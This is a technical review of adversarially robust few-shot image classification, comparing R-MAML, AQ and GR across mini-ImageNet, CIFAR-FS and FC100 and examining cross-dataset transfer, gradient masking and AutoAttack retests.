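$$\min_\theta\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(F_{\theta_i}, Q_i) + \gamma_{\mathrm{out}}\,R(F_{\theta_i}, Q_i)\Big], \qquad \theta_i = \arg\min_{\phi}\Big[L(F_\phi, S_i) + \gamma_{\mathrm{in}}\,R(F_\phi, S_i)\Big]$$

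Here N is the number of tasks and θᵢ are the weights after adaptation to task i. In the basic version, R is the adversarial training loss of Mądry and colleagues, averaged over the images in the set.

The inner loop takes only five gradient steps of size 0.01 from the shared weights θ, so it never reaches the minimum in the formula. The adapted weights therefore still depend on θ, and the outer loop can improve them by changing θ.

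| Method | γ_in | γ_out | Support images | Loss on query images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 0 | 0 | Clean | Clean only |
| R-MAML-both | Above 0 | Above 0 | Clean and attacked | Clean and attacked |
| R-MAML-out | 0 | Above 0 | Clean | Clean and attacked |
| AQ | 0 | ∞ | Clean | Attacked only |

AQ corresponds to an infinite γ_out. Dividing the outer loss by γ_out does not move the minimum, but the clean loss's weight then shrinks towards zero as γ_out grows, until only the attacked queries count. R-MAML-out with the basic robust loss is the same algorithm as AQ except that it uses γ_out = 0.2, so clean queries count five times as much as attacked ones.

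The table omits the setting with γ_in above zero and γ_out at zero, which would train for robustness in the inner loop alone. Wang and colleagues raise this possibility but report no results for it, so the R-MAML experiments only compare robust training in the outer loop with robust training in both loops. Goldblum and colleagues had dismissed robust training in the inner loop alone by argument. The closest experiment is their attempt to defend an ordinary MAML network at adaptation time. It reached 0.20% robust accuracy on 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, but the network's meta-training had included no attacks.

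### Robust training in one loop or both

The main experiment used 5-way 1-shot tasks from mini-ImageNet and a four-layer encoder. During training, a 10-step PGD attack perturbed the images by up to 2/255. Wang and colleagues then attacked the networks on 2,400 test tasks, with perturbation limits of up to 10/255.

R-MAML-out and R-MAML-both had almost the same robust accuracy at every perturbation limit, and both were well ahead of MAML. R-MAML-both also attacks the support images, but this added almost no robustness. At the training limit of 2/255, R-MAML-out had 40.9% natural and 22.9% robust accuracy, compared with 43.6% and 3.17% for MAML. AQ, which omits the clean query loss, had 29.6% and 24.9%, so dropping that loss raised robust accuracy by 2 points but lowered natural accuracy by 11.3 points.

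The robust accuracies of R-MAML-out and AQ are close to the 20% that guessing would achieve, even though the attack's perturbation limit was only 2/255, a quarter of the usual 8/255. R-MAML-out was 20.9 points above chance on clean images but only 2.9 points above it under attack, so its robust-to-natural ratio of 0.56 overstates its robustness. Its robust accuracy was even lower at larger limits. R-MAML-out and R-MAML-both are nearly tied, but both resist attack rather poorly.

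Wang and colleagues next tested whether adversarial training on the support images of each test task would improve R-MAML-out. Robust accuracy rose from 22.9% to 23.5%, while natural accuracy fell from 40.9% to 39.6%. Goldblum and colleagues had found an even smaller effect with AQ on 1-shot mini-ImageNet, where robust accuracy was 17.9% after clean adaptation and 17.87% after adversarial adaptation.

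### Whether adaptation changes the encoder at all

Wang and colleagues conclude that robust training in the outer loop is enough. In their view, it gives the network a robust representation of images that ordinary adaptation to a new task leaves intact.

Some of this follows from the training objective. R-MAML-out computes its robust loss after the network has adapted to clean support images, so training directly optimizes the starting weights for robustness after clean adaptation. Good test results under the same procedure cannot distinguish an encoder that was robust before adaptation from one that became robust during the five gradient steps.

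Earlier work on ordinary MAML makes the first possibility much more likely. In *Rapid Learning or Feature Reuse?*, Raghu, Raghu and colleagues (2019) trained MAML networks on mini-ImageNet in the usual way, then froze parts of them at test time. With all four encoder layers frozen, so that only the head could adapt, natural accuracy fell from 46.9% to 46.3% on 1-shot tasks and from 63.1% to 61.0% on 5-shot tasks. They also measured how similar each layer's output was before and after adaptation, on a scale from 0 to 1, and found values above 0.9 for the encoder layers and below 0.5 for the head. Although MAML can change every weight for a new task, it mostly reuses the encoder and refits the head.

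If R-MAML-out behaves the same way, clean adaptation can do little to damage a robust encoder, and adversarial adaptation can do little to improve one. Raghu and colleagues ran no attacks, though, so their results support this explanation only indirectly.

The explanation also does not fit one result on Omniglot, where Goldblum and colleagues' MAML network depended on adversarial adaptation after training with attacks on both support and query images. This dependence appeared on 1-shot tasks as well as 5-shot ones, with 82.23% robust accuracy after clean adaptation and 88.97% after adversarial adaptation. A network whose encoder held all its robustness should not depend so much on how it adapts. Wang and colleagues explain why one need not attack the support images, but not why doing so made this network dependent on attacked support images. Wang and colleagues ran R-MAML-both only on mini-ImageNet,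 where Goldblum and colleagues had seen hardly any such dependence either.

### Pictures of what a neuron responds to

Wang and colleagues also looked for robustness inside the encoder. They took one neuron from the layer just before the head, started from an ordinary photograph x, and searched for the change δ that most increased the neuron's output:

$$\max_\delta\; r_i(x+\delta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad -x_j \le \delta_j \le 255 - x_j$$

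The constraint only keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255, so the change can be far larger than any adversarial perturbation. The resulting image shows what excites neuron i.

The technique comes from Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*. They applied it to ResNet-50 networks, much larger than the usual few-shot encoders, trained on ImageNet and on a subset of it. The picture from an ordinary network often looked like the starting photograph or contained patterns meaningless to people. An adversarially trained network produced a recognisable feature, and the same neuron gave the same kind of feature from different starting photographs. They attribute this to adversarial training forcing a network to ignore small changes that people also ignore, which pushes it towards features that people use.

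In the R-MAML experiment, the pictures from R-MAML-both and R-MAML-out showed the outlines and colours of objects, while those from ordinary MAML did not. The pictures from R-MAML-out also looked much the same before and after clean adaptation, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that adaptation preserved the robustness.

Independent work gives some support for linking recognisable pictures with robustness. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained classifiers to have input gradients that look meaningful to people, and the classifiers became significantly more robust. The link therefore runs in both directions. But *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* (2023) distinguishes weak, intermediate and excessive robustness, which affect accuracy and the look of the gradients in different ways, so a clear picture does not measure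 how robust a network is. *Don't trust your eyes* (2023) warns that the input that maximises a neuron's output reveals little about how the neuron behaves on other inputs, which makes it possible to manipulate such pictures deliberately. Nobody has suggested that this happened with R-MAML, but a picture of the input that maximises one neuron's output is likewise limited evidence about the whole encoder.

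The R-MAML pictures come from one randomly selected neuron and a few photographs, with no numerical measure of similarity. The comparison before and after adaptation is the weaker part of this evidence, because Raghu and colleagues' results suggest that any MAML encoder, robust or not, would look much the same after adapting. The pictures are consistent with a robust encoder but add little to the accuracy figures.

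### Adapting the head alone, and attacking in one step

The paper's experiments on saving computation test that idea better. Raghu and colleagues had turned their finding into a method called ANIL ("almost no inner loop"), which adapts only the head in both training and testing. Wang and colleagues combined ANIL with R-MAML-out. They also tried replacing the 10-step PGD attack in training with a single FGSM step from a random starting point within the limit. The table gives their results on 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, again at ε = 2/255.

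| Method | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAML | 43.6% | 3.17% | 42 |
| AQ | 29.6% | 24.9% | 52 |
| R-MAML-out | 40.9% | 22.9% | 54 |
| R-MAML-out, head only | 37.46% | 22.7% | 36 |
| R-MAML-out, single-step attack | 40.82% | 23.04% | 44 |

With the encoder frozen during adaptation, robust accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The head learned from five clean photographs, so any robustness the network had on new classes must have come from its encoder. This is more direct evidence than the pictures, although robust accuracy is again within 3 points of chance.

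Natural accuracy fell by 3.44 points. But when Goldblum and colleagues restricted AQ to the last layer, both natural and robust accuracy rose. Their tasks had five labelled images per class, their perturbation limit was 8/255 and their outer loop had no clean loss. Any of these differences could explain the disagreement. In both experiments, freezing the encoder did no real harm to robust accuracy.

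The single-step attack saved 10 minutes per epoch with no measurable loss in performance, even though the test attack was 10-step PGD. ADML, which also trained on a single-step attack (FGSM), did badly against PGD. Two differences may explain why one step was enough here. The random starting point varies the perturbations, so the network cannot simply learn the pattern of a full step from the original image. Within 2/255, the loss is also probably close enough to linear for one step to achieve most of the possible increase. Wang and colleagues used the single-step attack in most of their remaining experiments.

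### Unlabelled images and the contrastive task

In few-shot learning, labels are scarce but unlabelled images usually are not. TRADES can use these images because its robust term compares two predictions and needs no label. Wang and colleagues replaced R with TRADES in the outer loop and added as many unlabelled images from the full ImageNet collection as mini-ImageNet contains.

They then added a second task, contrastive learning, which trains an encoder to recognise two versions of the same picture. The algorithm makes a second version x⁺ of each image x by cropping, rotating or otherwise transforming it, and the attacked image serves as a further version. If r(x) is the encoder's feature vector and the x⁻ are other images, the loss is

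$$\ell_{\mathrm{CL}} = -\log\frac{e^{\,r(x)\cdot r(x^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,r(x)\cdot r(x^+)/\tau} + \sum_{x^-} e^{\,r(x)\cdot r(x^-)/\tau}}$$

where τ is a constant that controls how sharply the loss separates near matches. The loss is low when the two versions of an image have similar features and other images have different ones. Since an attacked image counts as a version of the original, the encoder learns to keep its features still under attack. This term enters the outer loop with a weight of 0.1.

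Each cell below gives natural and robust accuracy on 5-way tasks. Wang and colleagues trained and tested separate networks for CIFAR-FS at the larger limit of 8/255.

| Method | mini-ImageNet, 1-shot (2/255) | CIFAR-FS, 1-shot (8/255) | CIFAR-FS, 5-shot (8/255) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 29.6% / 24.9% | 31.25% / 26.34% | 52.32% / 33.96% |
| R-MAML-out | 40.82% / 23.04% | 39.76% / 26.15% | 57.18% / 32.62% |
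| R-MAML-out with TRADES | 39.06% / 23.56% | 40.23% / 27.45% | 57.46% / 34.72% |
| The same, with unlabelled images | 37.1% / 25.51% | 40.59% / 28.06% | 57.62% / 34.76% |
| The same, with the contrastive task | 38.60% / 26.81% | 41.25% / 29.33% | 57.95% / 35.30% |

The full method has higher natural and robust accuracy than AQ in every column. R-MAML-out, which lacks the contrastive task, already had most of the advantage in natural accuracy because it keeps the clean query loss. On mini-ImageNet, its natural accuracy was higher than the full method's. The contrastive task added between 0.5 and 1.3 points of robust accuracy, but Wang and colleagues report no error margins.

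Unlabelled images helped most on mini-ImageNet, where they raised robust accuracy by almost 2 points. These images came from ImageNet, which also contains the test classes, and Wang and colleagues do not say whether they excluded those classes. For CIFAR-FS, they chose 500 images for each training class from another dataset, STL-10, and the gain on 5-shot tasks was 0.04 points.

Replacing the four-layer encoder with the 18-layer ResNet-18 lowered robust accuracy on 1-shot mini-ImageNet by about 5 points, to 21.47% for the full method and 20.05% for AQ. The choice of learner mattered more than any of the additions to R-MAML. On 5-shot CIFAR-FS, R2-D2 trained with AQ had 9.5 points more robust accuracy in Goldblum and colleagues' tests than the best R-MAML variant, even though it faced twice as many attack steps at the same perturbation limit.

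### A fixed encoder on images from elsewhere

If the encoder holds nearly all the robustness and adaptation adds almost none, the encoder has to be robust on a new domain before it sees any images from that domain. Its robustness is then limited to what it learned from the source images. This is an inference from the R-MAML results, and Wang and colleagues neither draw it nor test it. They report results on CIFAR-FS, Omniglot and mini-ImageNet, but they tested each network only on new classes from its own training dataset. Dong and colleagues later ran R-MAML across datasets.

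The reasoning is easiest to follow for a linear head. If w holds the head's weights for one class, a perturbation δ changes that class's score by

$$w\cdot\big(r(x+\delta) - r(x)\big)$$

The difference in brackets is how far the features move, and the encoder alone determines it. Adaptation sets w, so it can help only by giving little weight to features that an attacker can easily move. A few clean support images give no direct evidence of which features those are. Attacked support images give some, but using them on mini-ImageNet gained only 0.6 points.

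That figure comes from test classes that resemble the training classes, where a robust encoder needs little correction during adaptation. Adaptation might help more on unfamiliar images, especially if it could change the encoder. *Meta-ticket* (2022) describes BOIL, a MAML variant that freezes the head so that the encoder has to change for each task. BOIL was more accurate than both MAML and ANIL across domains, which suggests that reusing a fixed encoder is not the best approach in that setting. The comparison did not cover robustness to attack, and an encoder that changes more during adaptation could also lose more of its robustness.

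The inference also does not imply that a fixed encoder must fail on a new domain. Engstrom and colleagues reconstructed images from the features of their robust networks, and the results resembled the originals even for classes outside the training data and for structured random patterns. Some of what an encoder learns from adversarial training is evidently quite general. But they trained their networks on far more images than mini-ImageNet contains, and a recognisable reconstruction does not guarantee a correct classification under attack.

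## Robust accuracy when mini-ImageNet and CIFAR-FS are exchanged

An encoder that barely changes on a new task has to be robust on unfamiliar images from the start. At CVPR 2022, Dong and colleagues tested this robustness in AQ and R-MAML by training networks on mini-ImageNet and attacking them on CIFAR-FS tasks, then swapping the datasets. Their own method, which does no meta-learning, scored far higher. They attributed the gap to meta-learning overfitting to its training domain, but other explanations fit the scores about as well.

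### Adversarial training with three additions

Later work calls the method GR, after the "generalizable representations" in the paper's title. It is a form of robust transfer learning that uses ProtoNet's class prototypes as the head for each new task. Dong and colleagues added three components to this approach.

An auxiliary classifier predicts from an image's feature vector whether the image was clean or attacked. Its loss also trains the encoder, so the encoder has to keep traces of the attack in its features. R-MAML's contrastive task instead trains the encoder to give the clean and attacked versions of an image similar features. Dong and colleagues argue that retaining information about the perturbation helps an encoder handle it on new classes, but their only evidence for this is their scores.

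Another component gives each training image a weight between 0 and 1:

$$w(x) = \alpha\,\frac{1+\tanh(4-10\,t/T)}{2} + \beta\,\frac{v}{v_{\max}}$$

Here t is the number of PGD steps needed to change the network's prediction, T is the maximum number of steps, which is seven, v is the rise in the image's loss during the attack, and v_max is the largest such rise in the batch. Both α and β are 0.5. The part of the weight that depends on t is about 0.50 for an image that takes one step, 0.18 for one that takes three, and almost zero for one that takes all seven. Training therefore concentrates on the images that are easiest to attack.

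The last component is a purifier, a small network after the encoder that is trained to turn the features of an attacked image into those of the clean one. The encoder can therefore keep the traces of an attack for the auxiliary classifier, and the purifier can remove them before classification. In their tests, Dong and colleagues let the attacker compute gradients through the purifier as well.

On 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks with a ResNet-12 encoder, GR reached 64.60% natural and 50.71% robust accuracy. Adversarial training with prototypes, without any of the three components, reached 60.65% and 47.41%. Adding any one of them raised robust accuracy by 0.9 to 1.4 points. Dong and colleagues left the purifier out of the cross-dataset test because it only accepts features of a fixed size and the two datasets have images of different sizes.

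### The scores in both directions

The table gives natural and robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks, again under 20-step PGD, with the robust-to-natural ratio in brackets.

| Method | Trained on mini-ImageNet, tested on CIFAR-FS | Trained on CIFAR-FS, tested on mini-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| AQ | 61.05% / 37.33% (0.61) | 52.91% / 18.81% (0.36) |
| R-MAML | 45.34% / 14.99% (0.33) | 36.60% / 25.83% (0.71) |
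| GR without the auxiliary classifier | 61.53% / 46.85% (0.76) | 52.56% / 35.11% (0.67) |
| GR | 61.76% / 52.72% (0.85) | 53.72% / 40.40% (0.75) |

On clean images from the other dataset, AQ's accuracy was less than a point below GR's in both directions. Under attack, it was 15 points lower than GR's on CIFAR-FS and 22 points lower on mini-ImageNet. Each meta-learner fell below chance in one direction, but the direction varied.

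The auxiliary classifier added 5.9 points of robust accuracy in one direction and 5.3 in the other, but at most about one point of natural accuracy. Within mini-ImageNet, no component added more than 1.5 points. If these figures hold up, the auxiliary classifier helps much more on a new dataset than on new classes from the training dataset.

With one labelled image per class, GR's robust accuracy was 37.70% on CIFAR-FS and 27.62% on mini-ImageNet, and AQ's was 26.36% and 11.12%.

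### Lost accuracy and lost robustness

A network can do badly on the new dataset because it can't recognise the images, or because it recognises them but can't withstand the attack. Telling these causes apart requires a comparison with a network trained on the target dataset. Dong and colleagues report scores for such networks for all three methods, with ResNet-12 encoders.

When AQ was trained and tested on mini-ImageNet, it had 64.47% natural accuracy and 30.80% robust accuracy, a ratio of 0.478. When it was trained on CIFAR-FS instead, it had 52.91% and 18.81% on mini-ImageNet, so robust accuracy fell by 11.99 points. If the ratio had stayed the same, robust accuracy would have been 25.28%. Lower natural accuracy therefore accounts for 5.52 points of the drop, and the remaining 6.47 points are lost robustness.

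The same calculation for every method gives the following table. A negative number is a gain.

| Method and test dataset | Robust accuracy, trained on the test dataset | Robust accuracy, trained on the other dataset | Points lost through natural accuracy | Points lost through the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ on CIFAR-FS | 44.01% | 37.33% | 3.16 | 3.52 |
| AQ on mini-ImageNet | 30.80% | 18.81% | 5.52 | 6.47 |
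| R-MAML on CIFAR-FS | 34.77% | 14.99% | 10.74 | 9.04 |
| R-MAML on mini-ImageNet | 45.78% | 25.83% | 19.08 | 0.87 |
| GR on CIFAR-FS | 52.66% | 52.72% | 4.11 | −4.17 |
| GR on mini-ImageNet | 50.71% | 40.40% | 8.54 | 1.77 |

R-MAML's robust accuracy fell by about 20 points in both directions, but for different reasons. On mini-ImageNet, nearly all of the loss came from a drop in natural accuracy, from 62.75% after training on that dataset to 36.60% after training on CIFAR-FS. The model still resisted the attack on about the same share of the images it could recognise, so calling this a failure of robustness would be misleading. On CIFAR-FS, both natural accuracy and that share fell.

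The exact split depends on the order of the calculation. If the ratio changes first, it accounts for 7.88 of AQ's 11.99 points on mini-ImageNet, and natural accuracy accounts for the other 4.11. But R-MAML's loss on mini-ImageNet is not mainly a loss of robustness, whichever order is used.

### What to compare a transferred network with

How much robustness a network appears to lose on a new dataset depends on whether its score is compared with its score on the test classes of its own dataset or with the score of a network trained on the new one. AQ trained on mini-ImageNet had 30.80% robust accuracy on its own test classes and 37.33% on CIFAR-FS, so it appears more robust on the new dataset by the first comparison. By the second, it was 6.68 points worse than AQ trained on CIFAR-FS, which scored 44.01%. When AQ trained on CIFAR-FS was tested on mini-ImageNet, it fell 25.20 points below its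 score on its own test classes but only 11.99 points below AQ trained on mini-ImageNet.

The two comparisons disagree because mini-ImageNet is harder than CIFAR-FS under attack. AQ and GR both scored higher on CIFAR-FS when each was trained and tested on the same dataset. This may be partly because a mini-ImageNet image has almost seven times as many input values, so an attacker with the same ε can combine more small changes. Comparing with a network trained on the target dataset keeps the test images the same, so it is the better way to measure how much robust accuracy is lost by training on a different dataset.

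That comparison has a weakness, because the target dataset's training classes may prepare a model poorly for its test classes. FC100, for example, contains the same CIFAR-100 images as CIFAR-FS but assigns whole groups of related classes to either training or testing. *Adversarially Robust Few-shot Learning via Parameter Co-distillation* (Dong, Koniusz and colleagues, 2024) tested both methods on FC100. GR had 46.12% natural and 34.27% robust accuracy on 5-shot FC100 tasks after training on FC100, and 45.91% and 33.92% after training on mini-ImageNet. AQ's natural accuracy was 6.6 points higher after training on mini-ImageNet than after training on FC100, and its robust accuracy under PGD was about the same.

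On FC100, changing the dataset barely lowered accuracy under PGD. The networks trained on FC100 also had to classify unfamiliar kinds of objects, so a low score on another dataset does not always result from domain shift.

### The domain-overfitting explanation

Dong and colleagues suggest that training on many tasks from one domain makes a network overfit to that domain, which weakens its robustness on others. They did not test this explanation experimentally.

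The paper's own scores count against a simple version of the idea that meta-training overfits to the source domain. If it did, AQ should also have trouble with clean images from another domain, yet its natural accuracy fell by about as much as GR's. When tested on mini-ImageNet, most of the gap in robust accuracy between the two methods was there before any domain shift. GR led AQ by 19.9 points when both were trained on mini-ImageNet and by 21.6 when both were trained on CIFAR-FS. The effect of the shift looks larger in relative terms, because AQ kept 61% of the robust accuracy it had when trained on mini-ImageNet, while GR kept 80%. When tested on CIFAR-FS, GR's advantage grew with the shift in both points and relative terms.

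AQ, R-MAML and GR also differ in many ways besides whether they train on tasks. The encoder is the easiest of these differences to deal with. Dong and colleagues do not state which encoder they used in the cross-dataset test. The 2024 paper reports using ResNet-12 in its own version of the test, and its four AQ scores for mini-ImageNet to CIFAR-FS are identical to the original ones, so the original test probably used ResNet-12 too, at least for AQ.

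The adaptation procedure is a more serious problem, especially for R-MAML. GR computes prototypes, which involves no optimisation. R-MAML starts from a head suited to the source tasks and adapts it by a few gradient steps, five in Wang and colleagues' experiments. That may be too few for images from another dataset, which would explain why R-MAML lost 20 and 26 points of natural accuracy while AQ lost only 5 and 12. Computing prototypes with R-MAML's encoder would show whether the encoder or the adaptation had failed, but Dong and colleagues do not report this test. They also do not name the head they used for AQ.

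The scores suggest that the training ε did not put the meta-learners at a disadvantage. Dong and colleagues trained GR at 8/255 but do not give a training limit for AQ or R-MAML. Wang and colleagues had trained R-MAML on mini-ImageNet at 2/255, and a network trained that way would be weak against an attack at 8/255 in any domain. On 1-shot mini-ImageNet tasks with a four-layer encoder, their best R-MAML variant had 38.60% natural accuracy and 26.81% robust accuracy at 2/255. In the CVPR paper, R-MAML has 33.98% and 25.69%, against an attack four times as large. One would expect retraining at a larger limit to lower natural accuracy and make the network much more resistant in this way. A small training ε also cannot explain R-MAML's 14.99% on CIFAR-FS, because R-MAML trained on mini-ImageNet scored 45.78% on mini-ImageNet's test classes at 8/255.

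Image size also changes in the cross-dataset test. Dong and colleagues presumably fed each image to the encoder at its original size, since the purifier would have fitted both datasets if they had been resized to one size. An object that spanned 84 pixels in training might therefore span 32 at test time, and an encoder can fail on familiar content when its scale changes. Resizing all images to a common size before training would remove this difference, though enlarged CIFAR-FS images would still be blurrier.

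A fair test of the hypothesis would train the same encoder with the same attack and loss, once on tasks and once on all source classes, and then fit the same head to both on another dataset. The 2024 paper comes close to this, but only on CIFAR-FS. It measured robust accuracy with AutoAttack, which is stronger than PGD. With a ResNet-18 encoder, training on tasks gave 68.57% natural and 45.65% robust accuracy on 5-shot tasks, while training on all class labels gave 66.15% and 48.81%. With the larger ResNet-34, training on tasks gave 72.44% and 49.85%, and training on class labels gave 69.92% and 53.61%. Training on class labels therefore gained 3 to 4 points of robust accuracy and lost about 2.5 points of natural accuracy. This robustness advantage on new classes from the same dataset is modest, and far smaller than the gap between GR and AQ.

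### Two opposite findings about robust transfer learning

Goldblum and colleagues had found the opposite in 2020, when AQ beat robust transfer learning by 4 to 12 points under attack on 5-shot tasks. The two papers' results differ mostly in how well the transfer baseline performs. Subramanya and Pirsiavash provide a third set of measurements, from networks they trained with AQ's attack settings. The table compares plain adversarial training in all three papers on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks. The R2-D2 and MetaOptNet rows come from the AQ paper, the ResNet-18 rows from Subramanya and Pirsiavash, and the last row from the GR paper.

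| Encoder | Head for new tasks | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2-D2's encoder | Ridge regression | 39.13% | 25.33% |
| MetaOptNet's encoder | Support vector machine | 50.23% | 22.45% |
| ResNet-18 | Linear classifier | 59.30% | 27.96% |
| ResNet-18 | Calibrated centroids | 58.22% | 30.42% |
| ResNet-12 | Prototypes | 60.65% | 47.41% |

Robust transfer learning evidently need not have the low natural accuracy of the original baseline. Subramanya and Pirsiavash improved their linear baseline further by keeping a running average of the encoder's weights during training, and it reached 61.35% natural and 30.63% robust accuracy. AQ reached 59.32% and 32.18% on the same ResNet-18. On these figures, the two approaches are roughly equal on new classes, and AQ's large lead in 2020 came mainly from a weak baseline.

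To go beyond a tie, they changed the head. With so few support images, a class average can end up in an unrepresentative place, so their calibrated centroid moves it towards classes the network already knows. For a support image with features z, they find the m source classes whose average features are closest and compute

$$\mu = \frac{1}{m+1}\Big(z + \sum_{i=1}^{m}\mu_i^{\mathrm{source}}\Big)$$

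with m = 2. In a 5-shot task they average the five results for each class, and assign each query image to the centroid whose direction is closest to that of its features. With the averaged encoder this head reached 61.30% natural and 33.41% robust accuracy. It beat AQ by 1.2 points under attack on mini-ImageNet, 4.9 on CIFAR-FS and 7.2 on CUB, a dataset of 200 bird species.

They also fitted a third head to the same encoder, one that generates many artificial feature vectors around the support features and trains a classifier on them. Its natural accuracy was 59.78%, close to that of the other heads, but its robust accuracy was only 19.49%. So changing only the head on a robust encoder can lower robust accuracy by 14 points while natural accuracy stays within 2 points. Goldblum and colleagues had retrained the encoder for each head, so it was unclear how much of the difference came from the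 head itself. The result also makes it more important to know which head was used in the cross-dataset test of AQ, where it is unnamed.

Calibrated centroids rely on source classes that resemble the new ones, so they might work poorly on another dataset. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tested only new classes from the dataset they had trained on. Their version of AQ may also have been poorly tuned for some encoders. With DenseNet-121, its robust accuracy on 5-shot mini-ImageNet was 17.77%, compared with 27.89% for the linear baseline. They also mention that combining meta-learning with PGD was difficult at larger scale. In all three papers, the researchers' own method ranked first.

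The last row of the table is hard to explain. The plain ResNet-12 baseline had 17 to 19 points more robust accuracy than the ResNet-18 baselines, even though their natural accuracies were within 2.5 points of each other. Both groups trained with seven-step PGD and tested with 20 steps, at the same ε. Subramanya and Pirsiavash tried five encoders, including much larger ones, and achieved at most 36.06%. The two groups used different encoders, heads, learning rates and training lengths (100 versus 250 epochs), and any of these could matter. But the gap is more than five times the 3.3 points that GR's three components add together. Either some detail of training affects robust accuracy more than anything the papers propose, or the two groups did not measure the same thing.

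### Signs that the attack may be too weak

Some of the scores raise the second possibility. On 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks, R-MAML was less accurate under single-step FGSM (44.75%) than under 20-step PGD (45.78%), although FGSM should be the weaker attack. The 95% confidence intervals (±0.38 points) do not overlap.

One possible cause is that the network's gradients are useless to the attacker, which researchers call gradient masking. A simple way for this to happen is through overconfidence. In the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the score of class i is

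$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i - \mathbf{1}[i = y]$$

where p_i is the predicted probability of class i, and the last term is 1 for the correct class y and 0 for the others. If the network is so confident that the computer rounds the correct class's probability to 1 and the others to 0, every gradient is exactly zero. The sign of zero is zero, so PGD leaves the pixels where they are and the image counts as robust. Multiplying all the class scores by a large constant can produce this effect without moving a single decision boundary.

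A very jagged loss can also mislead an attacker, because the gradient at one point is a poor guide to the loss a few steps away. A single large step may then, by chance, do better than many small ones.

R-MAML's scores are inconsistent, however. In the 1-shot test, PGD lowered its accuracy to 27.46% and FGSM only to 34.75%, which is the expected order. The one-point reversal could also come from badly chosen step sizes in an attack, or from some other difference between the two runs.

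GR's scores at larger perturbation limits are weaker evidence of the same problem. The table shows robust accuracy under PGD on 5-shot mini-ImageNet tasks.

| Method | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 48.51% | 30.80% | 15.42% | 8.13% |
| R-MAML | 54.53% | 45.78% | 41.75% | 38.25% |
| GR | 57.12% | 50.71% | 47.39% | 42.43% |

GR lost only 8 points of accuracy when the perturbation limit doubled from 8/255 to 16/255, and R-MAML lost 7.5, while AQ lost almost 23. Dong and colleagues read this as further evidence that meta-learning overfits, although R-MAML is also a meta-learner and lost no more accuracy than GR. A network may be this robust beyond its training limit, but an attack that often gets stuck would also produce small drops, because a larger limit doesn't help an attack that can't find a useful direction.

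Raising ε much further would help tell these cases apart. At 128/255, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, because every pixel value is within 128 of the middle of the scale. No classifier can then beat chance, so any score above 20% would prove that the attack had failed. Subramanya and Pirsiavash ran this check on their own method and saw accuracy fall to zero. They also increased the PGD steps from 20 to 200, which lowered 5-shot robust accuracy only from 38.83% to 38.62%. GR's published scores only cover values of ε up to 16/255.

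Both checks only catch attacks that fail badly. Interval bound propagation can instead prove that no attack can succeed, by passing the whole permitted range of each pixel value through the network and computing how far the class scores could move. Subramanya and Pirsiavash trained a ResNet-18 for this kind of verification on CIFAR-FS, with calibrated centroids as the head. On 1-shot tasks it had 28.12% accuracy under PGD and a verified accuracy of 23.25%, so its true robust accuracy at 8/255 must lie between the two. This training lowered natural accuracy to 37.72%, about 11 points below ordinary adversarial training.

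### AutoAttack and the 2024 retest

Most defences have no such proof, so researchers have to look for better attacks. In a 2019 checklist, summarised in *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), Carlini and colleagues recommend using several kinds of attack, checking that each has converged, and designing adaptive attacks, which target the particular defence. The attack on GR was adaptive in one respect, because its gradients passed through the purifier.

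AutoAttack, by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, is a standard set of four attacks with fixed settings, so researchers can't weaken it by choosing a poor step size. An image counts as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly under all four attacks.

- Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss adjusts its own step size as it goes.
- A targeted version of Auto-PGD tries to push the image into particular wrong classes and uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the scores.
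- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses a decision boundary.
- Square Attack uses no gradients at all. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help.

The loss in the targeted attack is a variant of the difference of logits ratio:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = -\frac{z_y - \max_{i\neq y} z_i}{z_{\pi_1} - z_{\pi_3}}$$

The numerator is the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes, and the denominator is the difference between the highest and third-highest scores overall. Multiplying all the scores by 100 leaves the ratio unchanged, so overconfidence no longer hides the gradient. Square Attack covers cases where gradients are useless for other reasons. According to *Eliminating Catastrophic Overfitting Via Abnormal Adversarial Examples Regularization* (2024), the purpose of using AutoAttack is to avoid the "pseudo-robustness" that masked gradients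 produce.

AutoAttack usually gives a lower accuracy than PGD, even when the gradients are sound. In *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025), one ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier had 51.31% accuracy under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack, both at 8/255. A drop of several points therefore does not prove gradient masking. Another network in the same tests, trained on FGSM examples, failed completely under AutoAttack, with 0.00% accuracy despite 84.89% natural accuracy.

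Dong, Koniusz and colleagues applied AutoAttack to the few-shot methods in 2024. They focused on RESISTANCE, a new method that combines training on tasks with training on class labels, but retested the older methods for comparison. The results below are for 5-shot tasks with ResNet-12 at ε = 8/255, with each network trained and tested on the same dataset.

| Method | mini-ImageNet, PGD | mini-ImageNet, AutoAttack | CIFAR-FS, PGD | CIFAR-FS, AutoAttack |
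|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQ | 30.80% | 25.72% | 44.01% | 41.56% |
| R-MAML | 45.78% | 36.12% | 34.77% | 27.77% |
| GR | 50.71% | 47.59% | 52.66% | 50.91% |

R-MAML lost almost 10 points on mini-ImageNet, the largest drop in the table, in the same test where PGD had been a weaker attack than FGSM. PGD had clearly overestimated R-MAML's robustness there, although 36.12% is still well above chance. GR lost only 3 points, so at 8/255 its high score was not a product of weak step sizes or overconfidence. At 12/255, AutoAttack lowered GR's accuracy to 40.92%, compared with 47.39% under PGD.

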